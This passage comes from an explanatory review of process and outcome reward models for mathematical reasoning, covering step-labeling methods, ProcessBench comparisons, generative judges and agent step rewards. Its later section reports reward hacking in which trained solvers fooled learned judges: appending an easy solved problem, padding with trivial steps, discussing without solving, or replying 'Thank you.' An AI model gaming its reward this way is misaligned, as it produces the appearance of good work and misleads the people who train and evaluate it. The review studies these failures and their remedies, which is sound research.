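The PRM did best on every exam, including the two science exams, although its step labels came only from mathematics. The ORM did worse than a simple vote on every AP exam and beat it overall only because of the AMC questions. Each exam has few questions, so the individual rows are rough estimates. The PRM's lead over the ORM on the AMC questions is about three problems.

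OpenAI reported only how often the final answers were right. It did not have people check the steps of the solutions the PRM chose, so the study has no equivalent of DeepMind's trace error.

### Selecting solutions is different from training the solver

The solver stayed the same throughout the experiments. Lightman and colleagues state that they did not try to improve it with reinforcement learning, and Lightman called using the labels to train better solvers an open question. OpenAI's announcement of the results, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), nonetheless says that process supervision "directly trains the model" to reason in a way that people endorse.

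The distinction matters because a reward model's mistakes can do more harm in training than in selection. Suppose a PRM gives high scores to a certain kind of bad solution. If the solver rarely writes such solutions, the PRM will seldom have one to select. If developers train the solver on the PRM's scores, it will learn to write more of them. Selection also carries some risk, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a bad solution that scores highly. On the easiest fifth of the MATH problems, the ORM's accuracy fell slightly as the number of solutions grew, while the PRM's did not.

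Selection also can't produce a right answer that the solver never wrote, whereas training might. Lightman and colleagues argue that process supervision has a "negative alignment tax", meaning that the safer method also performs better. Their evidence supports this for choosing among solutions, but doesn't show what would happen if a solver were trained on the scores.

DeepMind's study included a small test of that, in which each solver wrote a single solution by always taking the most probable next token, with no reward model to choose among alternatives. The solver that had only imitated human solutions got 41.1% of the answers wrong. Further training reduced this to 35.0% when it used right answers, 34.4% when it used steps that the PRM preferred, and 31.2% when it used whole solutions that the ORM preferred. Human step labels therefore brought almost no benefit over answer checks in this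 test.

The test was not entirely fair to the PRM, because the methods searched for training examples differently. With the PRM, the solver proposed 96 versions of each step and continued from the best one. When the team chose step by step at test time instead of choosing among whole solutions, answer error rose by about one percentage point with the PRM and three with the ORM. Often all 96 proposals contained the same mistake, so they were far from independent.

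Later attempts to train solvers on step scores had mixed results. Pan, Lialin and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Reinforce Step by Step*, used PRM800K to build reward models for a 1.3-billion-parameter solver. Training on PRM scores raised accuracy on GSM8K by up to a third in relative terms but lowered it on MATH, while training on a reward model that scored whole solutions raised accuracy on MATH and lowered it on GSM8K. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, found that reward models that are good at selecting solutions can be useless or harmful in training. In contrast, *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) reports that small solvers that started at 33.1% on GSM8K reached 63.7% with process rewards alone and 53.8% with outcome rewards alone.

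### Why the two studies seem to disagree

DeepMind's best-known figures, 23.5% against 22.3% and 16.6% against 14.8%, compare ways of training a solver. In the second pair, an ORM chose the solutions for both solvers. These figures therefore can't contradict a finding about how to train a reward model. The DeepMind result that corresponds to OpenAI's is the change from 14.8% to 14.1% when a PRM replaced the ORM, and it also favors the PRM. The PRM's advantage was under one percentage point in DeepMind's study and almost six in OpenAI's, and that difference needs explaining.

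Lightman and colleagues attribute the difference to the amount of supervision. They had about 80 times as many step labels as DeepMind. The ratio of solutions used for outcome supervision to solutions with step labels also differed. DeepMind's ORM learned from 96 solutions per training problem, or roughly 680,000 in all, for a ratio of more than 400 to one. In OpenAI's large-scale test, the ratio was closer to ten or twenty to one. The experiments with small models support this explanation, because a little process supervision gave similar results to a lot of outcome supervision. *Math-Shepherd* (2023) adds that the source of the labeled solutions matters too. Its automatically labeled dataset, four times the size of PRM800K, gave better results with open models, which the paper attributes partly to PRM800K's use of solutions from GPT-4.

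Step labels might also help more on harder problems, where most solutions are wrong and learning that one is wrong gives little information. But OpenAI's PRM had an advantage at every difficulty level in MATH, including on the problems its solver found easiest, which weakens this explanation. It doesn't rule it out, because both reward models had also trained on the hard problems, and that training could have affected how they judged easy ones.

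Step labels seem to help weaker base models too. OpenAI's small models benefited from them despite having roughly 200 times less pretraining compute than GPT-4. However, the labels came from a PRM based on GPT-4, so the experiment shows only that a weak model can learn from a strong model's judgments.

How the teams used the scores probably also contributed to the difference in results. OpenAI used its PRM to choose among 1,860 solutions, and DeepMind used its PRM to choose among 96. In OpenAI's tests, the PRM's lead grew with the number of solutions. DeepMind also combined the scores with voting, which can hide differences between reward models when most solutions reach the same answer. OpenAI tried a similar weighted vote and saw no noticeable improvement, so the voting rule alone is unlikely to explain much of the difference.

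Of these explanations, the number of step labels has the best direct support, but neither team repeated the other's experiment with only that number changed.

### Where the benchmarks stand now

Both datasets are now too easy to distinguish the strongest models. Lightman considered GSM8K more or less solved in 2023, when GPT-4 scored about 92% and he estimated that 6% of the questions had mistakes in their answers. *Benchmark Health Index* (2026) calls it a saturated legacy benchmark. On MATH, OpenAI's o1 model reached almost perfect accuracy in December 2024, according to *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026). The 500 problems that Lightman's team held out became the popular benchmark MATH-500, but *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 no longer report a score on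 it. A reward model can barely improve accuracy when nearly every solution is already right, so repeating either study today would require a weaker solver or harder problems.

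## How do learned models judge steps, and how accurate are they?

A PRM learns to predict its labels, so its accuracy depends on what those labels measure. Human step labels like those in PRM800K are expensive, so most later PRMs use labels generated automatically from stored answers or another model's assessments. Some of these labels measure something other than correctness.

PRMs are usually discriminative, meaning they output only a score. Developers start with a language model, replace the layer that predicts the next token with one that produces a number between 0 and 1, and read that number at the end of each step. Training moves the number toward the step's label.

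### Getting labels without human labelers

Monte Carlo estimation derives a step's label from what happens after it. *Math-Shepherd* defines the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the right answer. To measure this, a model called the completer continues the solution *N* times from that step. The results can become a label in two ways:

soft label = (number of continuations that reach the right answer) / N

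hard label = 1 if at least one continuation reaches the right answer, otherwise 0

With *N* = 8, the team labeled about 440,000 solutions and trained PRMs on the hard labels. When these PRMs chose among 256 solutions per problem, they beat ORMs by 0.7 to 1.4 percentage points on GSM8K and by 1.7 to 4.1 on MATH, depending on the solver.

Developers can also ask a strong language model whether each step is correct. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) had a 72-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family check every step of 860,000 solutions. A model used this way judges correctness directly, but its mistakes end up in the labels.

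Implicit rewards need only a right-or-wrong label for each whole solution. The method uses two copies of a language model, a fixed reference and one that developers train. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, give the reward for step *i* as

rᵢ = β log [ π(sᵢ | p, s₁…sᵢ₋₁) / π_ref(sᵢ | p, s₁…sᵢ₋₁) ]

Here π and π_ref are the probabilities that the trained copy and the reference assign to step *s*ᵢ, given the problem *p* and the earlier steps, and β is a scaling constant. The step rewards add up to the log ratio for the whole solution. Developers train the copy so that this total is high for solutions with right answers and low for the rest, then use the individual rewards as step scores.

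For example, suppose the reference model assigns probabilities of 0.1 and 0.2 to two steps, and the trained copy assigns them 0.2 and 0.05. With β = 1, the rewards are log 2 ≈ 0.69 and log ¼ ≈ −1.39. They add up to −0.69, which the logistic function converts to a one-in-three chance that the answer is right. PRIME, a reinforcement-learning method from 2025, trains solvers on rewards of this kind.

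However, the outcome labels constrain only the total of the step rewards. As in Jia and colleagues' theorem about learning from totals, errors in the step rewards can cancel out, so a model may predict outcomes well and still mark the wrong step as the mistake. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) also trains a model to judge steps from outcome labels, but it assumes that a solution's answer is right only if every step is right, which is false for the trace in Ana's problem whose two errors cancelled.

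### Why the chance of success is a poor measure of correctness

Monte Carlo labels have a similar weakness. Suppose a completer continues eight times from the false equation "4 × 3 = 14" and still reaches the right answer six times, which gives the equation a soft label of 0.75. In a harder problem, a correct step might lead to the right answer in only one of eight continuations, for a label of 0.125. A PRM trained on these labels will score the false equation six times as high as the correct step.

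Hard labels don't solve the problem, because they mark both steps as correct, including the false equation. Requiring half the continuations to succeed would be worse, since it would accept the false equation and reject the correct step. When Zhang and colleagues tried thresholds from 1/8 to 7/8, their PRMs got worse as the threshold rose. They recommend counting a step as correct if any continuation succeeds.

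Random sampling adds more errors. If a correct step leads to success one time in eight on average, all eight continuations will fail about 34% of the time, and the step will get a hard label of 0. Running 64 continuations would nearly eliminate this error but would label more wrong steps as correct. A wrong step from which the completer recovers 10% of the time gets a hard label of 1 57% of the time with eight continuations, and 99.9% of the time with 64. More sampling gives a better estimate of the chance of success, but that chance doesn't measure whether the step is correct.

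*SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared Monte Carlo labels with human ones. On problems the completer rarely solved, the Monte Carlo labels tended to mark the first error too early, because the completer failed even after correct steps. On problems it usually solved, they tended to mark the error too late, because the completer corrected the first mistake and failed only after more had accumulated. A stronger completer therefore makes early marking less common but late marking more common.

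For the last few steps before the apparent error, their remedy divides each step's success rate by the completer's success rate on the whole problem, and caps the result at 1. A correct step with one success in eight then scores 1 if the completer solves the whole problem only one time in eight. If the completer always solves Ana's problem, the false equation would still score 0.75, which is lower than its hard label of 1 but much too high.

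### Human, judge and Monte Carlo labels compared

Researchers usually test step judges on ProcessBench, a 2024 benchmark of 3,400 model-written solutions in which people marked the first wrong step, if any. The problems come from GSM8K (400 solutions), MATH (1,000), and two benchmarks with olympiad-level problems, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH (1,000 each). A judge must identify the first wrong step or declare the solution correct.

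The score, called F1, combines accuracy on flawed solutions (*a*) with accuracy on correct ones (*b*):

F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

Because F1 is a harmonic mean, a judge can't score well by accepting almost everything. For example, a PRM that Zhang and colleagues trained on the *Math-Shepherd* data accepted 95% of the correct Omni-MATH solutions but found the error in only 4% of the flawed ones. The ordinary average of those two figures is about 50, but the PRM's F1 is 7.7.

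Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the same 7-billion-parameter model on labels from different sources. They tested each resulting PRM on ProcessBench and by using it to select one of eight solutions to each problem in seven mathematics benchmarks.

| Labels | Labeled solutions | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, *Math-Shepherd* data | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
| Monte Carlo, the team's own data | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
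| Judge model, the team's own data | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Human (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

Human labels gave the best ProcessBench score with the least data, even though they covered only MATH problems. The two middle rows use the same solutions, so the judge's lead over Monte Carlo estimation there comes from the labels.

The Monte Carlo labels had the highest F1 on GSM8K (74.0) but reached only 19.8 on Omni-MATH, compared with 44.3 for human labels. On Omni-MATH, the PRM trained on the team's Monte Carlo data accepted only 54% of the correct solutions, as we would expect if its training labels had marked many correct but difficult steps as wrong. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) also found human-style step annotations particularly important for ProcessBench, and reported a very low F1 for a PRM trained on automatically generated pseudo-labels.

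Monte Carlo and judge labels work better together. Zhang and colleagues kept only solutions where both methods agreed on the error's location. This removed about 60% of the data, yet the resulting PRM did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on all the judge's labels. They then filtered a larger collection from 3 million solutions to 1.5 million, and PRMs trained on it scored 73.5 with 7 billion parameters and 78.3 with 72 billion.

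### Why the order reversed in best-of-8

On the team's own data, PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels were the worst at finding errors and the best at choosing solutions, while those trained on human labels were the opposite. The main reason is that best-of-8 gives credit for a right answer even if the reasoning is invalid. Suppose two of eight solutions reach the right answer through an invalid step and the other six reach wrong answers. A perfect step judge would find a fault in all eight, so its scores would do little to separate the two with right answers from the rest. A PRM that estimates the chance of success would choose one of those two and get credit for it.

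In ProcessBench, 521 solutions, or 15.3%, reach the right answer despite a wrong step. The PRM trained on human labels identified the error in an average of 38.2% of these solutions across the four datasets, while the one trained on the *Math-Shepherd* data identified it in 3.8%. *Towards Generalizable Reasoning* (2026) found a similar pattern in other reward methods, whose scores correlated much more strongly with right answers than with valid steps. Lucky guesses scored about as high as sound solutions.

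Some PRMs effectively turn into ORMs, judging mainly the final answer. A solution's overall score often depends on its lowest step score, and in several open PRMs, including the one released with *Math-Shepherd*, the final step had the lowest score in more than 40% of solutions. Monte Carlo labels contribute to this because there is nothing left to continue once a solution has stated its answer, so the last step's label only records whether the answer is right.

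Results also depend on how step scores are combined. If each score is the probability that a step is correct, multiplying them gives a reasonable estimate of the probability that the whole solution is valid. Monte Carlo scores instead estimate the chance of reaching the correct answer from each step, so multiplying them counts the same uncertainty repeatedly. A solution with scores of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 would get a product of 0.32, even though its estimated chance of success has risen to 0.9. Zhang and colleagues found that using the last score alone worked much better for Monte Carlo PRMs, while products and minimums suited the others. The best-of-8 figures in the table use products, so they probably understate how well the Monte Carlo PRMs could perform.

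The reversal is also small. Monte Carlo labels lead human labels by 1.0 percentage point in best-of-8 but trail them by 16.4 points on ProcessBench. More than two-thirds of the lead comes from one of the seven benchmarks, Minerva Math, and human labels were slightly ahead on OlympiadBench. None of the four PRMs beat a majority vote, which scored 66.2%. The team's final 7-billion and 72-billion-parameter PRMs did, with 67.6% and 69.3%. A 72-billion-parameter ORM also did, with 68.9%, despite an F1 of only 38.9 on ProcessBench, which shows that a system can be good at choosing right answers but poor at finding wrong steps.

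### Judges that write a critique first

A discriminative PRM has to reach its judgment in a single pass. A generative PRM, as Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, define it, first writes an analysis of the step and then gives a verdict. Many such systems turn the verdict into a score by comparing the probabilities of the tokens "yes" and "no":

score = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

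While writing the critique, the judge can redo a calculation or try a counterexample, and developers can average the scores from several critiques. GenPRM, a 7-billion-parameter model that also writes and runs code to check steps, scores 74.3 on ProcessBench. Discriminative PRMs of the same size score 56.5 when trained on human labels and 73.5 when trained on filtered labels, so good labels can bring much of the same benefit.

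Writing critiques is slow. In *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured 0.0005 seconds per solution for a discriminative PRM and 0.031 seconds for a generative one that sampled ten critiques. The generative PRM took about 60 times as long, even though it stopped at the first error.

The critique is itself a reasoning trace, and it can be wrong even when the verdict is right. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) tested judges that choose the better of two responses, and reports correct choices with flawed critiques at rates of 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a 7-billion-parameter judge. The rate may be lower for step judges, because a judge can often guess the better of two responses but is less likely to guess the first wrong step in a long solution.

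A generative judge can also use information that most PRMs don't use. *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) gives its judge the later steps of a solution and the judge's own earlier verdicts. Reasoning models often explore an idea, abandon it and continue correctly, and a judge that sees only the steps so far may mistake the abandoned idea for an error. In the paper's analysis, adding the later steps reduced how often the judge misplaced the first error, from 37.6% of cases to 15.7%. But later steps don't exist yet when a system is searching for a solution step by step, so the solver has to finish each candidate before the judge can score it.

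### Do dedicated step judges still have an advantage?

The best results on ProcessBench come from models not trained specifically to judge steps. The table combines scores from *Is PRM Necessary?* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the Qwen comparison and *GPRM*.

| Judge | Type | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | Reasoning model, prompted to judge | 87.9 |
| QwQ-32B | Reasoning model, prompted to judge | 83.7 |
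| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning model, prompted to judge | 83.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Discriminative PRM, filtered labels | 78.3 |
| GPRM-14B | Generative PRM | 75.8 |
| GenPRM-7B | Generative PRM | 74.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Discriminative PRM, filtered labels | 73.5 |
| GPT-4o | Ordinary model, prompted to judge | 61.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | Discriminative PRM, human labels | 56.5 |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | Discriminative PRM, Monte Carlo labels | 31.5 |
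| EurusPRM-Stage2 | Implicit rewards | 31.3 |

Even the November 2026 comparison in *GPRM* includes no closed model newer than o1-mini, so current frontier models probably score higher. Newer models have done less well at judging agents that use tools. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), GPT-5.2-Chat averaged 61.1% at locating the first error across four sets of tasks, and a preview version of Gemini 3 Flash averaged 55.0%. Gemini's accuracy was 70.0% on question answering but only 53.2% on GAIA, a set of more complex tasks.

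Feng and colleagues attribute the success of DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B to reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. To test this, they trained a 7-billion-parameter base model with outcome rewards alone. It improved at finding errors as well as solving problems, and its error-finding score on GSM8K and MATH rose sharply within the first 80 training steps. This experiment is better evidence than the table, where the reasoning models also write a long analysis before each verdict and, in DeepSeek-R1's case, are larger. Some of the early improvement could still come from the base model learning to follow the judging instructions.

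Being able to solve a problem seems to help a model judge other solutions to it. In Feng and colleagues' data, an ordinary 32-billion-parameter Qwen model judged 73% of solutions correctly when it could solve the problem itself, but only 31% when it could not. For DeepSeek-R1, the figures were 82% and 69%. Some of this difference probably arises because solutions to hard problems are also harder to judge.

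Another experiment supports a more direct link. Giving the ordinary Qwen model its own solution as a reference raised its F1 from 45.1 to 63.9. Doing the same for QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 slightly lowered their scores, perhaps because they already work through the problem while judging.

These judges are still unreliable on problems they can barely solve, which is where people most need them. For one competition problem, QwQ-32B wrote 64 solutions and accepted 55, but only two of those were correct. DeepSeek-R1 accepted 39 of its own solutions to the same problem, and ten of those were correct.

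### Choosing among solutions from reasoning models

Since 2024, PRMs have also become less useful for best-of-*N* selection, at least with strong solvers. Feng and colleagues used the 72-billion-parameter Qwen PRM to choose among solutions that QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 wrote for three mathematics competitions. With 64 solutions per problem, the PRM was exactly as accurate as a majority vote for both solvers on all three competitions. When each solver scored its own solutions instead, the selected answers were more accurate than the vote in three of the six cases. AIME has only 30 problems a year, so these gains amount to one or two problems each.

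Dontsov, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) found a similar divide across seven models in *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck*. PRMs improved the results of instruction-tuned mathematics models, which write conventional solutions, but did not improve those of reasoning models and sometimes made them worse. The researchers think the PRMs had not learned to score the self-questioning and backtracking in reasoning traces, which conventional solutions lack.

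They also examined a Qwen PRM with sparse autoencoders, which decompose a network's internal activity into separate features. About 80% of the features they analyzed responded to formatting, such as spacing and punctuation, rather than to mathematics. This is a plausible reason why a change of style could mislead the PRM even when the mathematics is sound, although the 80% figure doesn't measure how much formatting influences the score.

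### Step judges outside mathematics

Lee and colleagues compared discriminative and generative versions of both ORMs and PRMs. In mathematics, where they trained on PRM800K, their results agreed with earlier work. The discriminative PRM beat the discriminative ORM. Both generative models did better still, and the generative ORM scored slightly higher than the generative PRM.

The team then trained the same four kinds of reward model on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions in 14 domains, including law, history and engineering. Each model chose among 16 solutions per question. The table gives the accuracy for two of the five solvers.

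| Chosen by | Llama-3.1-8B solutions | SmolLM3-3B solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 57.2% | 48.4% |
| Discriminative ORM | 65.4% | 61.1% |
| Discriminative PRM | 65.6% | 60.3% |
| Generative ORM | 70.0% | 65.3% |
| Generative PRM | 64.3% | 59.7% |

The step labels no longer gave an advantage, and the generative PRM fell behind. Lee and colleagues give several explanations, starting with solution length. If a PRM rejects a correct step 2% of the time, and a solution is rejected when any step is, it will wrongly reject 18% of correct ten-step solutions and 87% of correct 100-step ones. The paper also proves that, under certain assumptions, a PRM's expected squared error, on a logarithmic scale, grows at least in proportion to the number of steps, while an ORM's stays bounded. But the proof assumes that the random part of an ORM's error doesn't grow with length, so it can't establish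 that ORMs stay accurate on long solutions. The experiments are better evidence, and they did show PRMs losing more accuracy than ORMs as solutions grew longer.

The labels were also worse. A 70-billion-parameter language model produced the step labels for MMLU-Pro, while the outcome labels came from the answer key. In mathematics, deliberately corrupting the step labels made the discriminative PRM much worse. But relabeling the MMLU-Pro steps with a different model changed about 60% of the labels and raised that PRM's accuracy on the Llama solutions only from 65.6% to 66.6%. Either the new labels were also poor, or label noise is not the main problem.

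Another problem for the generative PRM was that its training data included few critiques of long solutions. The team kept a critique only if its verdicts on the steps matched the labels, and long solutions offered more chances for a mismatch. Only 28% of the critiques met this condition, compared with 51% for the generative ORM. The generative PRM tended to help least in the domains where this filtering changed the mix of solution lengths most.

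The generative ORM is instructed to verify the solution step by step before judging the answer, so its success doesn't show that checking steps is pointless. Its accuracy fell sharply when the intermediate steps of some mathematics solutions were replaced with steps from other solutions, so it was not just recognizing right answers. But it isn't trained on step labels, and it has no rule that one wrong step makes the whole solution incorrect.

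That rule does the most damage when a solution makes a mistake and still reaches the right answer. PRMs did particularly badly on such solutions in ProcessBench, and larger PRMs did worse than smaller ones. But Lee and colleagues scored the judges' verdicts there against whether the final answer was right, so a PRM lost credit for correctly reporting a wrong step. A step judge should reject a solution like Ana's, whose errors happened to cancel out, but not one that corrects its own mistake. A test based only on answers penalizes both rejections equally.

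## What happens when a model is rewarded by a learned judge of its steps?

DeepSeek tried PRMs while developing DeepSeek-R1 but dropped them. The revised version of *DeepSeek-R1* explains why in an appendix on unsuccessful attempts. Steps in general reasoning are hard to define, and their correctness is hard to determine because automatic labels may be poor and human labeling doesn't scale. The appendix adds that a learned judge "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and that retraining the judge takes more computation and complicates training.

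"Inevitably" is stronger than the paper's evidence. In the main text, DeepSeek says only that learned reward models, including ORMs, are susceptible to hacking in large-scale reinforcement learning. The appendix contains no figures for the PRM experiments, which DeepSeek warns don't prove that the approach can't work. DeepSeek accepts there that PRMs are good at ranking finished solutions, but found their benefit in training too small to justify the extra computation. DeepSeek did see signs of hacking with another learned judge, which scored how helpful general responses were. The team used that kind of reward only for the last 400 steps of a 1,700-step training stage.

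### How solvers learned to exploit the judge

*ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) provides a later example of reward hacking. It used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter solver on the judgments of 14-billion-parameter generative models. In the simplest version, the reward was the judge's final verdict on the whole solution. With PRMs as judges, the reward reached its maximum of 1.0 within 50 to 100 training steps, while accuracy on MATH-500 and AIME fell almost to zero.

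The solver had learned to append an easy problem it could already solve. One question asked how many minutes a walk takes, including a stop at a coffee shop (the answer is 204). The solver answered 2.5, then multiplied a small matrix by −½, and the judge gave the whole response full marks. An ORM trained on the same data lasted until about training step 400 before it collapsed too, so judging each reasoning step before the verdict gave no protection. The team fixed the problem by requiring exactly one answer, with nothing after it.

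Another version of the reward gave 60% of the weight to the verdict and 40% to the share of steps that the judge marked correct. With this version, the training reward and the number of steps rose together. On a problem about number bases, the solver wrote 19 steps at training step 80 and 39 at training step 270. The longer solution used separate lines for remarks such as the fact that a number is written in base *b*. Both solutions reached the right answer, but the longer one wrongly listed 14 among the divisors greater than 16 and later discarded it.

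A reward that divided each step's score by the number of steps had the opposite effect, and the solver began to put its entire solution into one step. This happened because training subtracts the average reward from each step's reward. Suppose the average is 0.2. Each step of a perfect ten-step solution earns 0.1, which becomes −0.1 after the subtraction, so the solution totals −1. The same solution written as a single step earns 1 − 0.2 = 0.8.

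### Why adding up step scores rewards padding

Suppose a judge gives each step of a five-step solution a score of 0.9, for a total of 4.5. If the solver adds five trivially true statements that also score 0.9, the total becomes 9, although the solution is no better. Averaging the scores would give 0.9 both times, but it doesn't entirely remove the incentive to add filler. If one of the original five steps is wrong, 80% of the steps are correct, and adding five true statements raises that to 90%.

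Researchers have proposed several ways to keep a model from earning more reward by padding its solution. In the table, the solution is correct and had a 0.4 chance of success at the start.

| Reward for the whole solution | Five steps | Ten steps, five of them padding |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of scores | 4.5 | 9.0 |
| Minimum score | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Total change in the chance of success | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Potential-based bonus | −0.4 | −0.4 |

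### Scoring a solution by its worst step

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, identify the summing of step scores as the main cause of reward hacking with PRMs. Their method, PURE, uses the minimum instead. Every step up to and including the worst one is credited with the worst step's score, and later steps get 0. In practice, the method multiplies each score *r*ᵢ by a weight and adds up the results:

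wᵢ = exp(−rᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(−rⱼ / T)

The team set *T* to 0.1. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 then combine to about 0.20, so the worst step determines almost the whole reward.

The paper shows the difference between summation and the minimum on a real nine-step solution with a wrong answer, scored by a PRM that could give negative scores. The first three steps only discussed how to approach the problem, and they scored well. Under summation, the first step's credit was +2.54, so training would have encouraged the discussion and discouraged the attempt to solve the problem. With the minimum, the credits ranged from −0.05 to −0.32, and the first wrong step had the lowest.

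Solvers trained on the sum of step scores learned to discuss problems without solving them. Training collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 average accuracy on five benchmarks had fallen from 39.5% to about 30%. When Cheng and colleagues trained the same solver on the minimum step score, using a PRM alone, its average accuracy rose to 49.3%, slightly above the 48.3% they obtained with answer checks alone. This method also needed about 30% as many training steps as answer checks to reach the same accuracy on MATH-500.

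Using the minimum step score as the reward removes the incentive to pad but rewards writing less, because another step can lower the minimum but never raise it. Around step 270, the solver began to reply with "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing. The PRM reads from left to right and scores each step using only the text up to that point, so it gave these harmless openings high scores even when nothing followed. The same kind of hacking appeared in every run that relied only on the PRM.

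Adding answer checks for about 800 of the 8,000 problems prevented this and raised average accuracy to 53.3%. Most of that improvement came from one benchmark, AMC 2023, where the solver got 33 of 40 problems right instead of 24. On the other four, the solver averaged about 46% with the combined reward and just over 45% with either reward alone. The paper also reports the best checkpoint from each run, which makes small differences less reliable. But two other solvers also scored higher with the combined reward than with answer checks alone, by 2.7 and 3.8 percentage points.

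### Rewarding progress

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, reward a step for how much it changes the chance of reaching the right answer. This is the advantage that Jia and colleagues recommend as a step reward. The changes telescope, meaning that the intermediate terms cancel when added:

(Q₁ − Q₀) + (Q₂ − Q₁) + … + (Qₙ − Qₙ₋₁) = Qₙ − Q₀

*Q*₀ is the chance of success at the start, and *Q*ₙ is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A trivial statement leaves the chance of success unchanged, so it gets no reward.

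The chance of success depends on which model finishes the solution. If the solver finishes it, measuring the solver's progress adds no new information, because outcome-only reinforcement learning already favors steps that improve the solver's chances. If the solver nearly always fails, its progress is also close to zero at every step. Setlur and colleagues therefore measure progress with a separate model, called the prover. A very strong prover is no better, because it can succeed even after a bad step. The best prover is one whose success depends on the solver's steps, and it can be weaker than the solver.

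The reward for a step *a* in state *s* combines the two models:

Q_solver(s, a) + α × A_prover(s, a)

Here α sets the balance between the solver's chance of success after the step and the prover's progress. The method credits each step only with its own progress. If it also credited the step with the progress of all later steps, the terms would telescope to the final outcome minus the prover's current chance of success, which would be outcome supervision with a different baseline.

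With solvers from Google's Gemma 2 family, this approach improved accuracy by more than 6% over outcome rewards and needed five to six times fewer samples during reinforcement learning. Training a model to predict progress also required the prover to finish many partial solutions.

Progress doesn't measure validity, so the false equation that restores the correct answer in Ana's cancelling trace would earn a positive reward. Setlur and colleagues accept this, arguing that step rewards should serve the final answer and that a solver may need to write trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps while searching for it. Stuhlmüller and Byun instead wanted a supervisor to endorse each step on its merits.

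Errors in the learned estimates can also let a model raise its reward again by padding its solution with trivial steps. If the judge predicts each step's progress separately and gives trivial steps +0.02 instead of 0, fifty of them will add 1 point to the reward.

### Bonuses that cannot change the goal

Potential-based shaping is an older solution to the problem of misleading intermediate rewards. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described it in 1999, and Setlur and colleagues took it as a starting point. The designer chooses a function Φ, the potential, that says how promising each state is. Each step then earns a bonus on top of the outcome reward:

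bonus = Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

Without discounting, later rewards count as much as earlier ones, so the intermediate values of the potential Φ cancel and the bonuses add up to Φ(end) − Φ(start). If the designer sets Φ to 0 for every finished solution, the total is −Φ(start), which is the same for every solution to a given problem. The bonuses therefore can't change which solution is best, even if the potential is badly wrong.

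This guarantee also means that shaping can't make a solver prefer valid steps, because the valid trace of Ana's problem and the one that adds the shelves would receive the same total reward. The bonus doesn't help if GRPO gives each solution a single total, because GRPO subtracts the group's average, which removes the constant that the bonus adds to every total. The bonus can help when training credits steps separately. A step's credit is then the final outcome minus the potential of the state before that step, which can make learning faster and less noisy.

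If the designer uses a judge's scores as the potential and doesn't set the final score to 0, the total reward depends on how highly the judge scores the finished solution. The solver can't gain by padding, but it can still gain by appending an easy problem, as in the ScalePRM experiments.

### Step rewards for agents

Some of the largest reported gains come from agents, which act in an environment over many steps and, early in training, often fail completely. In *Decision Models Are General-Purpose Process Reward Models*, Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on two agent tasks. ALFWorld is a text game with household chores, such as putting a heated cup in a cabinet. WebShop simulates an online shop where the agent must find and buy a specified product.

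Their method, DM-PRM, uses a commercial model that answers yes-or-no questions with probabilities. After an episode ends, the model estimates whether each action made progress toward the goal. It needs no training on step labels. The method compares each probability *p* with those for the other actions in the group:

credit = (p − group mean) / max(group standard deviation, 0.1)

It adds the credit, multiplied by a weight, to the action's usual advantage. An action therefore has to score above average to earn anything, and useless actions get negative credit. In the first round of training, every attempt failed in 9 of 16 groups on ALFWorld and 14 of 16 on WebShop. Answer-based GRPO can't learn how to do the task from such groups, but the judge can still identify useful actions in them.

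The table shows success rates after training. GiGPO and GraphGPO assign credit to individual actions using only outcomes, by comparing attempts that pass through the same situation.

| Training method | ALFWorld, familiar rooms | ALFWorld, new rooms | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 66.3% | 63.7% | 59.1% |
| GRPO with the judge | 90.0% | 92.9% | 72.2% |
| GiGPO | 86.3% | 86.6% | 66.1% |
| GiGPO with the judge | 91.3% | 93.5% | 69.6% |
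| GraphGPO | 88.6% | 88.3% | 73.8% |
| GraphGPO with the judge | 94.0% | 93.6% | 75.9% |

The judge added 13 to 29 percentage points to GRPO, but only 2 to 7 points to the other two methods. Much of the gain over GRPO therefore comes from assigning credit to individual actions, which can also be done using outcomes when attempts overlap. The gain of 2 to 7 points is better evidence of what the judge contributes.

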